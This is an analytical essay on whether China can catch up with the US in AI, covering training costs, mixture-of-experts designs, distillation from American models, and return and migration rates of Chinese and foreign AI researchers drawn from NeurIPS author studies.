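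DeepSeek's final training runs have been cheap by industry standards. An H100 running at 40% of its top 16-bit speed would need about 2.4 million hours to do the 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations used to train V3. At $2 an hour, renting the chips would cost about $5 million, and 100,000 H100s could finish in a day. DeepSeek then turned V3 into its reasoning model R1 with perhaps a fifth more compute, going by Epoch AI's figures. These figures leave out staff, failed runs and experiments.

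Much of the saving comes from using only a few of a model's experts at a time, a design called mixture of experts. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active at a time. Epoch AI's estimate of its training compute, 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, fits about 36 trillion tokens of text:

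6 × 22 × 10⁹ × 3.6 × 10¹³ ≈ 4.8 × 10²⁴

Using all the parameters for every token would have taken 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than ten times as much. The real saving is smaller because a model with all its parameters active would normally perform better than a mixture-of-experts model of the same size. Kimi K3 takes the design much further. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of its 896 experts at a time, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot AI unveils Kimi K3, the world's largest open-weight AI model*.

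The design saves arithmetic, but every expert still has to be in memory. Kimi K3's published weights take up about 1.56 terabytes, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Huawei's Ascend 950DT carries 144 gigabytes, so holding the model takes 11 of them. This is a problem for China because its chipmakers are shorter of memory than of anything else. The design does make Chinese labs less dependent on arithmetic, but it gives them no advantage over American labs, which can also use it.

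Moonshot says that Kimi K3's architecture gets 2.5 times as much out of each unit of compute as Kimi K2's. Part of this comes from two new methods that help information persist from layer to layer. It isn't clear how much of K3's improvement comes from greater efficiency, because K3 is also the largest open-weight model so far. Mowshowitz thinks its size accounts for many of its gains, and that a Kimi model that big might have done about as well without the new architecture.

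How much such improvements help a lab with few chips depends on whether they save the same share of compute in small runs as in large ones. If they do, the lab can find them with little compute and benefit as much as anyone else. If the savings grow with the size of the run, the labs with the most chips benefit most, and a lab that can run only small experiments may never notice the best ideas. Moonshot's comparison can't settle this, because the company made it itself and covered only its own models.

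Chinese models are also cheap to use, but how much they save depends on which American model they are compared with. UK AISI calculated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven tests, with costs ranging from 53% lower to 41% higher than GPT-5.4 mini's. American labs get most of the same savings when they build small models.

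Published research spreads these methods quickly. Moonshot released K3's technical report along with software for fast attention calculations, communication between a model's experts, and running large numbers of agents, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Any lab, Chinese or American, can build on the report and the software.

### Distillation

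Distillation is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In the fullest form, the weaker model learns to match the probabilities the stronger one gives to every possible next token. Outsiders can't usually get those probabilities from a closed model, but they can ask it millions of questions and train on the answers. They can also have it grade their own model's attempts, which scaling01 counts as a kind of distillation.

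Training a weaker model on a stronger model's good answers can save a great deal of compute, because the weaker model avoids most of the failed attempts that reinforcement learning would otherwise take. This is especially useful when the stronger model shows its reasoning.

American labs and officials accuse Chinese companies of large-scale distillation. Anthropic has repeatedly reported tracing such campaigns to Chinese labs. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "industrial-scale" distillation, according to aicentral's *A week of new models*. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese labs deny that their progress depends on distillation. Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and wants Washington to restrict them, so its claims alone shouldn't be treated as conclusive, but the Chinese labs have just as much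 reason to deny relying on distillation.

Outside observers mostly think Chinese labs do use distillation, but that it explains only part of how well their models perform. Mowshowitz described GLM-5.2 as distilled from Claude in *GLM-5.2 Is The New Best Open Model*. He thinks Claude's outputs clearly helped Kimi K3 too, but come nowhere near fully explaining its performance. He also thinks K3 is further behind in pretraining than in the later stages of training, which is consistent with distillation because it mostly helps with those later stages.

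The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness at hacking and math could be a sign of distillation, since it does so much better on popular benchmarks. This is weak evidence, because a lab that put most of its effort into coding and office work would get the same uneven results without distillation, and the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for K3 included no hacking tests and little serious math. The blogger scaling01's attempt to date the start of large-scale distillation is no stronger. Scaling01 calculated that Chinese labs began to improve faster than American ones between August and October 2025, but doesn't consider this a very good estimate and lists several other possible causes.

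American labs made distillation harder in late 2026. Anthropic described stronger defenses in October, and labs have increasingly hidden their models' reasoning from users. Tom's Hardware cites a report by The Information that this has become a problem for DeepSeek. Tom's Hardware also gives an estimate that the lag could grow to about nine months, from three to six. But Chinese labs keep what they have already learned, and they can still train on any answers they manage to collect.

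### Whether a follower can become the leader

Many people argue that a short lag doesn't show that China could overtake the US, because following takes fewer resources than leading. The leader has to try many ideas that fail, and followers can then see which ideas worked, even when the leader keeps the details secret. OpenAI's o1 had already shown that long reasoning worked, so DeepSeek knew before it built R1 that the idea was worth the compute. By Raschka's count, R1 came out 130 days after an American model first reached R1's score.

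A little algebra makes the argument clearer. Let G be the lag in months, and suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month. Without copying, the follower would make only a months of progress in the same time. Copying also lets it close a share k of the remaining gap each month. The lag stops changing when:

G = (1 − a) / k

By the rough formula used earlier, a lab with a fifth of its rival's compute would progress at about 40% of the rival's speed, so a is 0.4. If the lag holds steady at six months, copying must close a tenth of the gap each month. If American countermeasures halved that share, the lag would eventually double to 12 months, but after a year it would still be just under nine.

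Nathan Lambert writes in his newsletter Interconnects, in *What comes next with open models*, that open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind and that the gap has stayed remarkably stable, although the labs that make them have far smaller budgets. He had expected the difference in compute to widen the gap, according to 4o4-ai's *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). This stability has puzzled people who follow open models, but it would make sense if copying gets easier as a lab falls further behind. A large difference in compute would then lengthen the lag without making it grow indefinitely.

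In this simple model, copying alone never takes the follower past the leader. To overtake, a Chinese lab would have to progress faster than its rival even with nobody to copy, which means a would have to be greater than 1. The length of the lag alone can't show how much a Chinese lab discovers for itself, because a lab that copies quickly and discovers little could have the same six-month lag as one that copies slowly and discovers a lot.

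People who expect China to catch up think its labs discover a lot. They can point to ResNets, the Kimi model that Cursor built on, and R1, which other labs widely imitated. These examples are good evidence that Chinese labs don't only copy, but they don't show that China is about to take the lead, because American labs can use the published methods too.

Staying close behind the best models is also hard. Amazon has far more money and chips than Moonshot, but when it published the weights of its Ergo model on December 1, Ergo was 175 days behind the best closed models. That is nearly three times the lag of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro when its weights came out. If copying were enough, Amazon should have been at least as close, so Moonshot's researchers must be doing something well that money can't easily buy.

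Extending current trends doesn't resolve the dispute, because the result depends on the measure. Mozilla, a nonprofit that promotes open models, estimates that in September they trailed closed models by 4.4 months in the length of tasks they could complete. It estimates that this length doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates, open models would catch up in about 11 months. On Artificial Analysis's main index, scaling01's trend lines show Chinese models passing American ones in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index the lines never cross. Anthropic gains 18 to 25 points a year on Epoch AI's index, depending on whether Mythos Preview is counted, while Z.ai gains 16 and Moonshot 14.

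Better evidence would come from tasks where there is little to copy. If Chinese labs can make discoveries as well as follow others, they should do about as well on new, private tests as on famous ones, and sometimes be the first to succeed at a new kind of task. So far they do worse on private tests, and Epoch AI recorded no Chinese model at the frontier from 2023 to 2025. In preliminary results from July, Kimi K3 scored below the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro on very hard math problems. Chinese models have had the best scores on a few narrow tests, such as designing web pages, but American labs had already shown that models could do that kind of work. A shortage of chips for experiments could also explain these results, so they don't prove that Chinese researchers lack ideas.

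The American measures against distillation offer another test, since labs that relied on copying should now slow down. But Washington restricted rented chips within weeks of Anthropic's new defenses, so either change could cause a delay. Comparing labs could help separate the two effects. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on chips abroad, while DeepSeek is moving its training to Huawei chips. If Moonshot and Alibaba fall behind in 2027 and DeepSeek doesn't, the loss of rented chips is the more likely cause. If all three fall behind by about the same amount, distillation probably mattered more than they admit, though trouble with Huawei's chips could also hold DeepSeek back.

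## Whether Chinese-born researchers go home

In 2023, there was good evidence that few Chinese-born scientists who trained in the US went back to China. The usual measure is the stay rate, the share of foreign graduates still in the country some years after finishing their degrees. For Chinese citizens with American doctorates, it was about 90%.

### The nine-in-ten figure

The figure for how many Chinese graduates stay in the US comes mainly from *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot, 2022), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). It uses a government survey of about 125,000 people with American doctorates. Roughly 55,000 Chinese citizens earned American doctorates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics between 2000 and 2015, and about 50,000 of them, or roughly 90%, still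 lived in the US in February 2017. The rate for graduates from countries other than China and India was 66%.

The survey, taken at a single point in time, included people who had graduated 16 years earlier and people who had just finished. Among Chinese graduates, 96% of those from 2000–01 were still in the US, compared with 85% of those from 2010–11. If Chinese graduates gradually returned home, the oldest groups would have the lowest stay rates. Corrigan and colleagues concluded that most Chinese graduates who leave do so straight after graduating.

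Stay rates in AI are similar. CSET found that about 90% of foreign students with AI doctorates took a job in the US, and more than 80% stayed for at least five years. The researchers wrote in Good Authority that the long-term rate for Chinese graduates was above 90%. They saw no decline among people who graduated up to 2018, but a five-year stay rate can only cover people who graduated at least five years before it was measured.

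Surveys like these can miss people who leave. The National Science Foundation warned that graduates living abroad were less likely to answer its 2019 survey, so Corrigan and colleagues used the 2017 survey instead. Stay rates also include people who live in the US but hold a second post in China, which some Chinese research programs allow, as Axios (2022) pointed out.

Official Chinese statistics seem to show that most students who go abroad return, but they are weak evidence about AI researchers. Kwan's *The Wave of Chinese Researchers Returning Home under the Trump Administration* reports that 703,500 students left China to study abroad in 2019 and 580,300 came back, a return rate of 82.5%. That rate divides one year's returns by the same year's departures. It also covers students of every subject and level in every country, most of whom never start a doctorate.

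*A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) poses a more serious challenge. It matched American dissertations to the graduates' later publications and used the addresses on those publications to see where they worked. About 10% of graduates left the US within five years and 25% within 15 years (20–30% in AI). These rates include Americans, who rarely leave. If nearly all the leavers were foreign, about half of foreign graduates would have left within 15 years. In the government survey, only 27% of foreign graduates from 2000–03 had left by 2017.

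The estimates probably differ because they count different people. Shvadron and colleagues included only people with at least five later publications, which left out many who joined American companies and stopped publishing. They also counted all nationalities, and Chinese graduates have been much more likely to stay than most. The 90% figure is probably about right for everyone with a doctorate, but a little high for those who keep publishing research.

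### A hundred researchers, six years later

Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, tracked leading AI researchers through a period of poor US–China relations. In a sample of 675 people with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, one of the top AI conferences, 100 had a first degree from China and were doing research at an American institution. In 2025, 87 of those 100 were still at American institutions, ten worked for Chinese companies or universities, and three had gone elsewhere.

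Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies and 40 were professors. The other six were finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Sheehan and Zhuang call the result good and perhaps surprising news for the US.

With a sample of only 100, ten departures to China are consistent with a true rate of anywhere from about 5% to 18%. Even 18% over six years would be low, so the finding that most established researchers stayed is solid.

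The study covers only people who were already in the US in 2019. It cannot show how many Chinese students decided after 2019 not to come, or how many came later and went home. It also ends before the departures of 2026.

A headcount also doesn't measure how much each person mattered. The US kept nearly nine-tenths of the group, but the ten who went to China included Yang Zhilin, who finished a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon and in 2023 founded Moonshot, one of China's six main AI labs. Another founded a startup, two took leading AI jobs at large technology companies, and five became professors at top universities.

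### What has changed since

The 2019 sample was the first in a series that tracks where NeurIPS authors come from and where they work. The think tank MacroPolo ran that round and the next, *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023), which covered the 2022 conference. The Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (September 2026) covers the 2025 conference. All three rounds treat the country of a person's first degree as their country of origin.

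| Share of NeurIPS authors | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese origin | 29% | 47% | 57% |
| American origin | 20% | 20% | 13% |
| Working in the US | 59% | 42–46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 11% | 27–28% | 41% |
| Of those of Chinese origin, working in China | 37% | 57% | 69% |
| Of those of Chinese origin, working in the US | 56% | 32% | 21% |

The ranges for 2022 are there because published accounts differ slightly, and the last two figures for 2019 include students.

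The US and China have swapped places in six years. The share of authors working in China has risen by 13 or 14 percentage points since 2022. About half of that gain came from Chinese universities producing a larger share of the authors, and half from a larger share of those authors working in China. If the share working in China had stayed at 57%, the gain would have been about six points.

The US has still not lost people in absolute terms. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022. If the number of authors grew at the same rate, about 80% more researchers of Chinese origin were working in the US in 2025 than in 2022. Segye Ilbo's *최상위 AI 인재들, 美보다 中 많이 선택…韓 4위 부상* reports the counts behind the 2025 percentages: 2,300 people in the sample had moved to the US from other countries and 155 had left it, while China had gained 118 and lost 1,847.

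NeurIPS papers are an imperfect guide to the people who build frontier models. The leading American labs now publish little of their work, so many of their researchers don't appear in the count, while labs such as DeepSeek publish a lot. The conference has also grown so much that researchers with papers accepted in 2025 were a less select group than those in 2019.

A bigger drawback here is that the series only compares the country of someone's first degree with the country where they work now. A researcher who studied in Beijing, spent ten years in California and then returned is counted the same as one who never left.

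The Economist looked only at Chinese NeurIPS authors with graduate degrees from abroad. In 2019, 12% of them had gone back to China. By 2025, 28% had, according to *The returnees* (Liu, 2026). In KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, a Chinese doctoral student at the University of Texas guessed that 30% of the AI researchers around them went back.

The Economist's return rate of 28% is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's ten in 100. Sheehan and Zhuang followed people who already had American careers in 2019, while the Economist's figure includes recent graduates and people who studied outside the US. The simplest explanation is that settled researchers mostly stay and new graduates go home more often than they used to. This fits the older finding that Chinese graduates who leave usually do so straight after graduating.

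Some researchers who had settled abroad have also returned, and to important jobs. Wu Yonghui, a vice president of research at Google who helped develop its Gemini models, joined ByteDance in 2025 and now heads research at its AI arm. Tencent made Yao Shunyu, formerly of OpenAI, its chief AI scientist. In January 2026 Zhou Hao, who had led reinforcement learning for Gemini, joined Alibaba. Liu notes that such people are still few, but many of them become executives, chief scientists or professors. Tencent says work on its Hunyuan models has picked up a lot since Yao arrived, though it has an interest in saying so.

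Returns have also risen in other sciences. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) describes a Stanford study of 1.2 million scholars, in which the number of ethnically Chinese scientists moving to China from abroad rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Kwan cites another count, in which 11,259 scientists returned from the US alone between 2000 and 2021. Of these, 4,940 returned in the last four years, or about 1,200 a year, compared with 350 a year before 2018.

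These are large increases from a low base. Even if all 1,200 a year had come from the 50,000 Chinese graduates CSET counted in the US, they would have been only 2.5% of that group. The real share is smaller because many more Chinese scientists than that live in the US. The group Sheehan and Zhuang studied lost people to China at a similar rate, a little under 2% a year.

### Why people leave or stay

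American policy has given Chinese researchers several reasons to leave. From 2018 the government restricted student visas and discussed banning Chinese students. Under the China Initiative, which also began in 2018, the Justice Department prosecuted researchers over suspected ties to China, and many of the best-known cases later failed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42% said they felt the US government had racially profiled them. Chinese researchers told Metz and Tan that they avoid traveling abroad in case officials don't let them back into the US (*In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research*).

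Suspicion inside companies can also lead researchers to quit, but they don't always leave the country. A different researcher named Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google in 2025, partly because Anthropic's executives had publicly described China as a serious security threat.

Relying on people's stated plans would also overestimate how many will go. In a survey from the winter of 2021–22, 61% of Chinese scientists and engineers in the US were considering leaving, according to Kwan, but far fewer have left.

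The difference in pay is harder to establish. Qian's estimate is the lowest, putting Chinese pay at an eighth of American pay. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told Times Higher Education that Silicon Valley packages are often two or three times those at big Chinese technology companies. Allen Sun, a headhunter in Beijing, said in Mint's *China's best and brightest tech talent is going back to China* that some of his clients let him match or beat American salaries. Sun flew to California when Meta announced in April 2026 that it would cut a tenth of its staff.

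These accounts probably describe different people. Sun is paid to persuade people to move, and the companies that hire him badly want a few particular researchers. A postdoctoral researcher in Singapore told Liu that leading Chinese companies were offering technical managers 2–3 million yuan a year, roughly $300,000–450,000. Elite specialists in China can now earn up to 20 million yuan, or nearly $3 million, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). That is very high pay in Hangzhou, but Meta was offering packages of $100 million in 2025. China can therefore compete on pay for most good researchers, especially given its lower living costs, but not for the few whom American companies want most.

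The research people can do in China has probably changed more than the pay. Matt Sheehan told KrASIA that five or ten years ago, anyone who wanted to do the best AI research had to come to the US, but that this is no longer true. In 2023, Pan Zizheng, a new PhD graduate, chose DeepSeek over Nvidia when few people had heard of DeepSeek. Within two years, its app was the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store.

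Returning can also bring more authority. Some Chinese people in the US say it's hard for them to get promoted into leadership there, while Chinese universities offer new arrivals the right to supervise students and build a team. Zhu Song-Chun went back in 2020 after 28 years in the US and founded an institute in Beijing that works on artificial general intelligence. He told a friend that he had returned for resources he could never get in America, not to help China win.

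Returning to China has drawbacks besides lower pay. Lee mentions bureaucracy, political constraints on academic life and the loss of foreign collaborators. AI researchers may also have less computing power for their own ideas, although someone hired as chief scientist will be among the first to get it.

Researchers who return may also find it harder to leave again. When Meta wanted to buy Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore, the Chinese authorities investigated the deal and reportedly barred its chief executive and chief scientist from leaving the country. Since early 2025 officials have also advised leading AI experts not to visit the US, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Liu cites. Such restrictions keep people in China from leaving, but they also give researchers still in California a good reason to hesitate before returning. Damien Ma, who co-wrote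 the 2026 NeurIPS study, thinks incentives are much better than restrictions at keeping talented people.

### The researchers who never left

Most leading Chinese AI researchers never left China, so they don't face a decision about returning. The best-studied example is DeepSeek. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the careers of the 223 people credited on the company's first five papers. They found employers or universities for 201 of them, of whom 111 had only ever studied or worked in China. Only 49 had ever studied or worked at an American institution, 31 of them for just a year.

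The Hoover Institution published an update in June 2026 that added two later papers and brought the total to 356 people. Of the 271 whose careers are known, 145 (53.5%) had worked only in China, slightly below 55% a year earlier. Among those who had worked in more than one country, 70.3% ended up in China.

This last figure covers only people who helped write a paper for a Chinese company. We would expect most of them to be in China, so the figure shouldn't be read as a return rate. A study of OpenAI's authors would likewise show most of its Chinese-born researchers ending up in the US. The update presents the result as evidence that American institutions are failing to keep the people they train, but to show that, the study would also have to count the people who stayed in the US and never worked for DeepSeek.

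The data also seem to mix up some researchers. The original study used OpenAlex, an automated catalog of research papers, which lists some of DeepSeek's authors as working at Boston Children's Hospital and at Otsuka, a Japanese drug company. Many Chinese researchers have the same name, so the catalog probably merged different people's records, though a few authors may have changed fields. Mistakes like these usually make careers look more international than they were, so the true share who never left China could be above 53.5%.

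The Brookings commentary *Why China is winning in tech* describes DeepSeek's team as entirely educated in China. That is probably an exaggeration, since the Hoover update found American affiliations for 80 people, even if some are mistaken identities. The founder of Moonshot, another Chinese lab, did his doctorate in Pittsburgh. Still, it's fair to say that a Chinese lab can now fill most of its research jobs with people trained in China.

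Chinese companies also recruit heavily from one another. Nearly 70 technical specialists left ByteDance's main AI team in the year to November 2026, and about 30 of them went to Tencent, according to ChinaTechNews. Recruiters say that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still afford to pretrain large models, so the best researchers have fewer places to go and the remaining labs have more candidates.

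China's labor ministry estimates that the country is short of more than five million AI professionals. Nearly all of them would work on applying AI, though, and a frontier lab employs only hundreds or a few thousand people. China could therefore be short of ordinary AI engineers and still have enough researchers for several such labs.

### What a wave of returns would change

The 2025 NeurIPS sample gives a rough idea of how much returns could matter. It includes 4,174 people working in China and 3,514 in the US. About 1,250 of those in the US are of Chinese origin. If a tenth of that group went back, China would have 3% more researchers and the US nearly 4% fewer. If all of them did, China would have 30% more and the US 36% fewer.

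The rough formula used earlier for talent and compute converts these numbers into rates of progress, assuming China has a fifth of the American compute. With today's researchers, China would progress at about 46% of the American pace. That would rise to 48% if a tenth of the Chinese-origin researchers in the US went back, and to 64% if all of them did. The exact figures don't mean much, because the calculation treats all researchers as equally good and all NeurIPS authors as if they worked on frontier models. But they suggest that even an extreme wave of returns would not make up for the shortage of chips.

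Low return rates no longer hold China back much. They would be a serious handicap for a country that trained few researchers and relied on their return from abroad, but China now has more NeurIPS authors than the US, even though a fifth of Chinese-origin authors work in the US.

The US has more to lose because it relies more heavily on these researchers. In the 2025 sample, slightly more of the researchers working in the US had first degrees from China than from the US. Metz and Tan report that seven of the 11 researchers Mark Zuckerberg named when he announced Meta's Superintelligence Lab in June 2025 were born in China. A drop in the number of students arriving may eventually hurt American labs more than departures do. The effect would be slow, because someone who decides against an American doctorate in 2026 would not have finished it until about 2031.

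The main objection to these counts is that the people with American experience are unusually good. In the Hoover update, the 80 DeepSeek researchers with American ties averaged 4,108 citations each. Such averages are unreliable, because mistaking one researcher for a professor of medicine can add thousands of citations. Medians are safer, and in the 2025 study the median was 565 citations for people with American ties and 249 for the whole group. Only ten of the 31 people who worked on all seven DeepSeek papers had spent their whole careers in China, a much lower share than in the company as a whole.

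This doesn't prove that time in America made them better, because universities and companies abroad tend to pick people who are already promising, and older researchers have had more time to travel and collect citations. Shvadron and colleagues found that across the sciences, graduates who stayed in the US got slightly more citations per paper in their first five years than those who left. The average returnee is therefore probably no better than the average graduate who stays in the US, even though the returnees who make the news are exceptional.

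A few exceptional people can still matter a great deal. Lee worries most about what she calls tacit knowledge, such as knowing which research questions are worth asking. A scientist from an American lab also knows which expensive experiments failed, which labs rarely publish. Chinese labs are short of chips for experiments, so a colleague who can tell them what not to try is more useful to them than to an American lab. But this kind of knowledge goes out of date within about a year, so a Chinese lab that relied on it would need to keep hiring people who had just left American labs.

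## Whether foreign researchers would move to China

Hazell also doubted whether researchers who aren't Chinese would move to China, and so far very few have. In the Carnegie Endowment's sample of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, 118 of the 4,174 people working in China (fewer than 3%) had first degrees from another country, compared with about 65% of those working in the US.

### What researchers said in 2019

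The best evidence on where AI researchers want to live is now old. *The Immigration Preferences of Top AI Researchers* (Zwetsloot, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey of people who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, another leading machine-learning conference. The survey went to 3,030 researchers by email in autumn 2019, and 524 replied. One question asked which countries they had "a greater than 25% likelihood of moving to for work or study" within three years. People could name several countries, but not the one they already lived in.

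| Country | Share of non-residents who might move there | Respondents already living there |
|---|---|---|
| US | 58% | 209 |
| UK | 35% | 54 |
| Canada | 28% | 22 |
| Switzerland | 25% | 22 |
| France | 16% | 25 |
| China | 10% | 21 |
| Singapore | 8% | 3 |

Even the 10% for China overstates its appeal to foreigners. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports that 53% of respondents with first degrees from China named China. Only around 5% of everyone else did. Wherever respondents had studied, at least 50% of them named the US. Only 41 respondents named China at all, and most of them seem to have been Chinese citizens, so the 5% represents at most 20 people.

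In choosing a country, 91% of respondents said professional opportunities mattered, 79% said lifestyle and culture, and 66% said the political climate. Fewer than half picked ease of immigration. Nearly 70% of those living in the US called visa problems a serious obstacle to AI research there, compared with 16% of those in China (only about three people). Zwetsloot and colleagues concluded that the US was attractive but hard to get into, while China's main problem was that few foreigners wanted to move there.

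Only 17% of the people invited to take the survey answered, and their views may have differed from those of the people who didn't. The survey also predates the pandemic, ChatGPT and DeepSeek. No newer survey seems to ask AI researchers the same question.

However, what people did afterwards fits their answers fairly well. About 26% of the 2025 NeurIPS authors with first degrees from outside the US were working in the US, while 2.7% of those with first degrees from outside China were working in China. That ratio of about ten to one is close to the ratio between the 58% and the 5% in the survey.

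### Who has moved

The Carnegie study's most widely quoted figure is that there are 30 researchers of Chinese origin in the US for every researcher of American origin in China, where origin means the country of their first degree. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* describes the second group as researchers who moved from the US to China, which makes the ratio sound like a return rate. The sample has about 1,250 researchers of Chinese origin in the US, so it should have about 40 of American origin in China. The ratio was 46 to one in 2022, but that year's sample was much smaller, so a handful of people could account for the difference.

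China has no official count of the foreign scientists who move there, and journalists' lists mix them with returning Chinese scientists. *In the race to attract the world's smartest minds, China is gaining* (McCarthy, Jiang and Xiong, 2025) counts at least 85 scientists who had left US jobs for full-time posts at Chinese institutions since the start of 2024. Just over half a dozen of them worked on AI.

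*Brains on the move* (2026), an AFP report in Malay Mail, found that at least 20 prominent scientists had moved to China in a year. The Europeans it names had not fully committed to the move. Roland Eils, a German medical scientist, works part-time at a university in Shanghai, and Jason Chapman, an expert on insect migration, was on a long secondment to Nanjing.

Students may matter more. Academics told AFP that China was becoming popular with foreigners at the start of their careers, and a Tunisian doctoral student of AI in Shanghai praised the scale of the research and how fast labs get built. The US acquired much of its research workforce this way. Simon (2026), in a brief for the Quincy Institute, describes how American universities attract good foreign students, bring them into research networks and keep many of them through their most productive years. China could do the same, but a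 student who arrives in 2026 won't lead a research team for some years.

### What China offers

Since 2008 the Thousand Talents Plan has offered eminent scientists fast hiring and large grants, and cities such as Shenzhen have their own programs. The K visa, which China introduced on October 1, 2025, lets young foreigners with backgrounds in science and technology come without a job offer or a sponsor. TRT World's *China rolls out K-visa targeting global talents as Trump tightens H‑1B access* (2025) reports that Beijing announced the K visa six weeks before President Trump announced a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, the main American work visa for skilled foreigners. Many people nonetheless saw the K visa as a response to the fee.

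Reports conflict on what benefits the visa offers. TRT World, part of Turkey's state broadcaster, lists tax benefits, help with housing and international schooling for children. The Greek news site Reporter.gr wrote in the week of the launch that the official guidelines gave no details of financial incentives, permanent residence or support for families, and were vague about who qualified.

Fast Company's *China's K-visa aims to poach foreign tech workers from the U.S* cites an immigration consultant in Shanghai who said many skilled workers in India and Southeast Asia were interested in the visa. Some young Chinese people were less pleased with it, since nearly 18% of non-students aged 16 to 24 had no job.

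If the 2019 survey is still a good guide, the K visa won't help much, because it reduces paperwork, which was not what kept foreigners away. Better jobs would help more, and China now has them. Damien Ma, who led the Carnegie study, says that Chinese AI pay has come quite close to Silicon Valley's, though others estimate that Chinese pay is much lower.

### What keeps people away

Most survey respondents cared about both politics and quality of life, which supports the two obstacles that Hazell named. Politics may put off people living in Asia less, since only 41% of respondents there said that a country's political climate mattered to them, compared with around two-thirds of those in Europe and the US. A professor in Japan who studies universities told AFP that newcomers to China also worry about academic freedom.

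Language, which Hazell's summary didn't mention, may be a bigger obstacle at the labs. Most Chinese technology companies work in Mandarin, according to Reporter.gr, so a foreigner who doesn't speak it has few employers to choose from. China also rarely gives foreigners citizenship, and its tension with India could limit how many Indians it admits.

Beijing added limits on travel in 2026. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reported in May that important AI staff at companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to go abroad. Officials choose people by the importance of their work to the country, regardless of seniority. By September, some executives' spouses and children also needed approval, according to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026). The New Indian Express'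 *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) reports that separate rules on exit bans, which apply to Chinese citizens, took effect on September 15.

A foreign passport may therefore protect a recruit from the exit bans, but it isn't clear whether the approval system covers foreigners. Even if it doesn't, foreign recruits would join teams whose leaders can't freely attend conferences abroad. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Sydney, joked in Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* that moves to China "might be one way journeys". The limits could also lead young Chinese engineers to go abroad early, before their work is important enough to put them on the list.

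### Leaving the US for somewhere else

The Trump administration has given foreign researchers several reasons to avoid the US. The H-1B visa fee applies only to new applicants and affects Indians most, since they received 71% of H-1B approvals in 2024, compared with about 12% for Chinese applicants. In July 2026 the government limited student visas to four years (Chen, 2026, *China hints at retaliation after US tightens student and journalist visa rules*), but many doctorates take longer. A federal judge blocked the limits in September, according to the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (*US judge blocks new stay limits for foreign students, journalists*, 2026), but students choosing a university can't be sure the limits won't return. The administration also proposed deep cuts to research funding, though by September 2025 Congress looked likely to reject the worst of them.

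Many scientists in the US say they might leave. Chemistry World's *Researchers in the US much more likely to consider moving abroad* describes an Elsevier survey in which 40% of researchers in the US were considering a move abroad within two years, up 16 percentage points in three years. The worldwide figure was 29%. In a March 2025 poll by the journal *Nature*, which Kwan cites, about 75% of respondents were considering leaving the US. Both surveys covered scientists in general, and the difference between their results suggests that such figures depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded.

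The 2025 NeurIPS sample showed little sign of an exodus of AI researchers from the US, since far more people had moved there than had left. That isn't very reassuring for the US, because many of those people chose where to study or work before the recent changes.

Even if many leave, most will probably not go to China. In the 2019 survey, respondents named countries other than the US 565 times, counting only those on the survey's list. China got 41 mentions (7%), mostly from Chinese citizens, while the UK, Canada and Switzerland together got 352. TRT World reports that Germany, the UK, Canada and South Korea have announced plans to attract people whom the H-1B fee keeps out. *Scientific Talent in America* (2026), from the AAU, an association of research universities that opposes the cuts, adds that India is trying to bring its scientists home.

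Researchers who leave the US can still work for an American lab. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a researcher who gives up on a US visa and goes to work there is still helping an American company. American visa policy could badly damage American universities while hurting the labs much less, and China would gain only the small share of researchers who chose to move there.

### Whether China needs them

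More than half of the 2025 NeurIPS authors took their first degrees in China, though City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* cites a count by The Economist that puts the share at exactly half. A country that trains so many researchers can staff its labs without foreigners. If China had ten times as many foreign researchers, or 1,180 in the NeurIPS sample instead of 118, it would have about 25% more researchers in total. By the rough formula used earlier for talent and compute, it would then make progress a little over 10% faster. Immigration matters far more to the US than to China. Li Yaqi, a researcher in Singapore, says in CNA's *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* that America's advantage in AI has been "institutionally American but demographically global". If the US lost all its foreign researchers, including the Chinese, it would slow to about 60% of its present pace.

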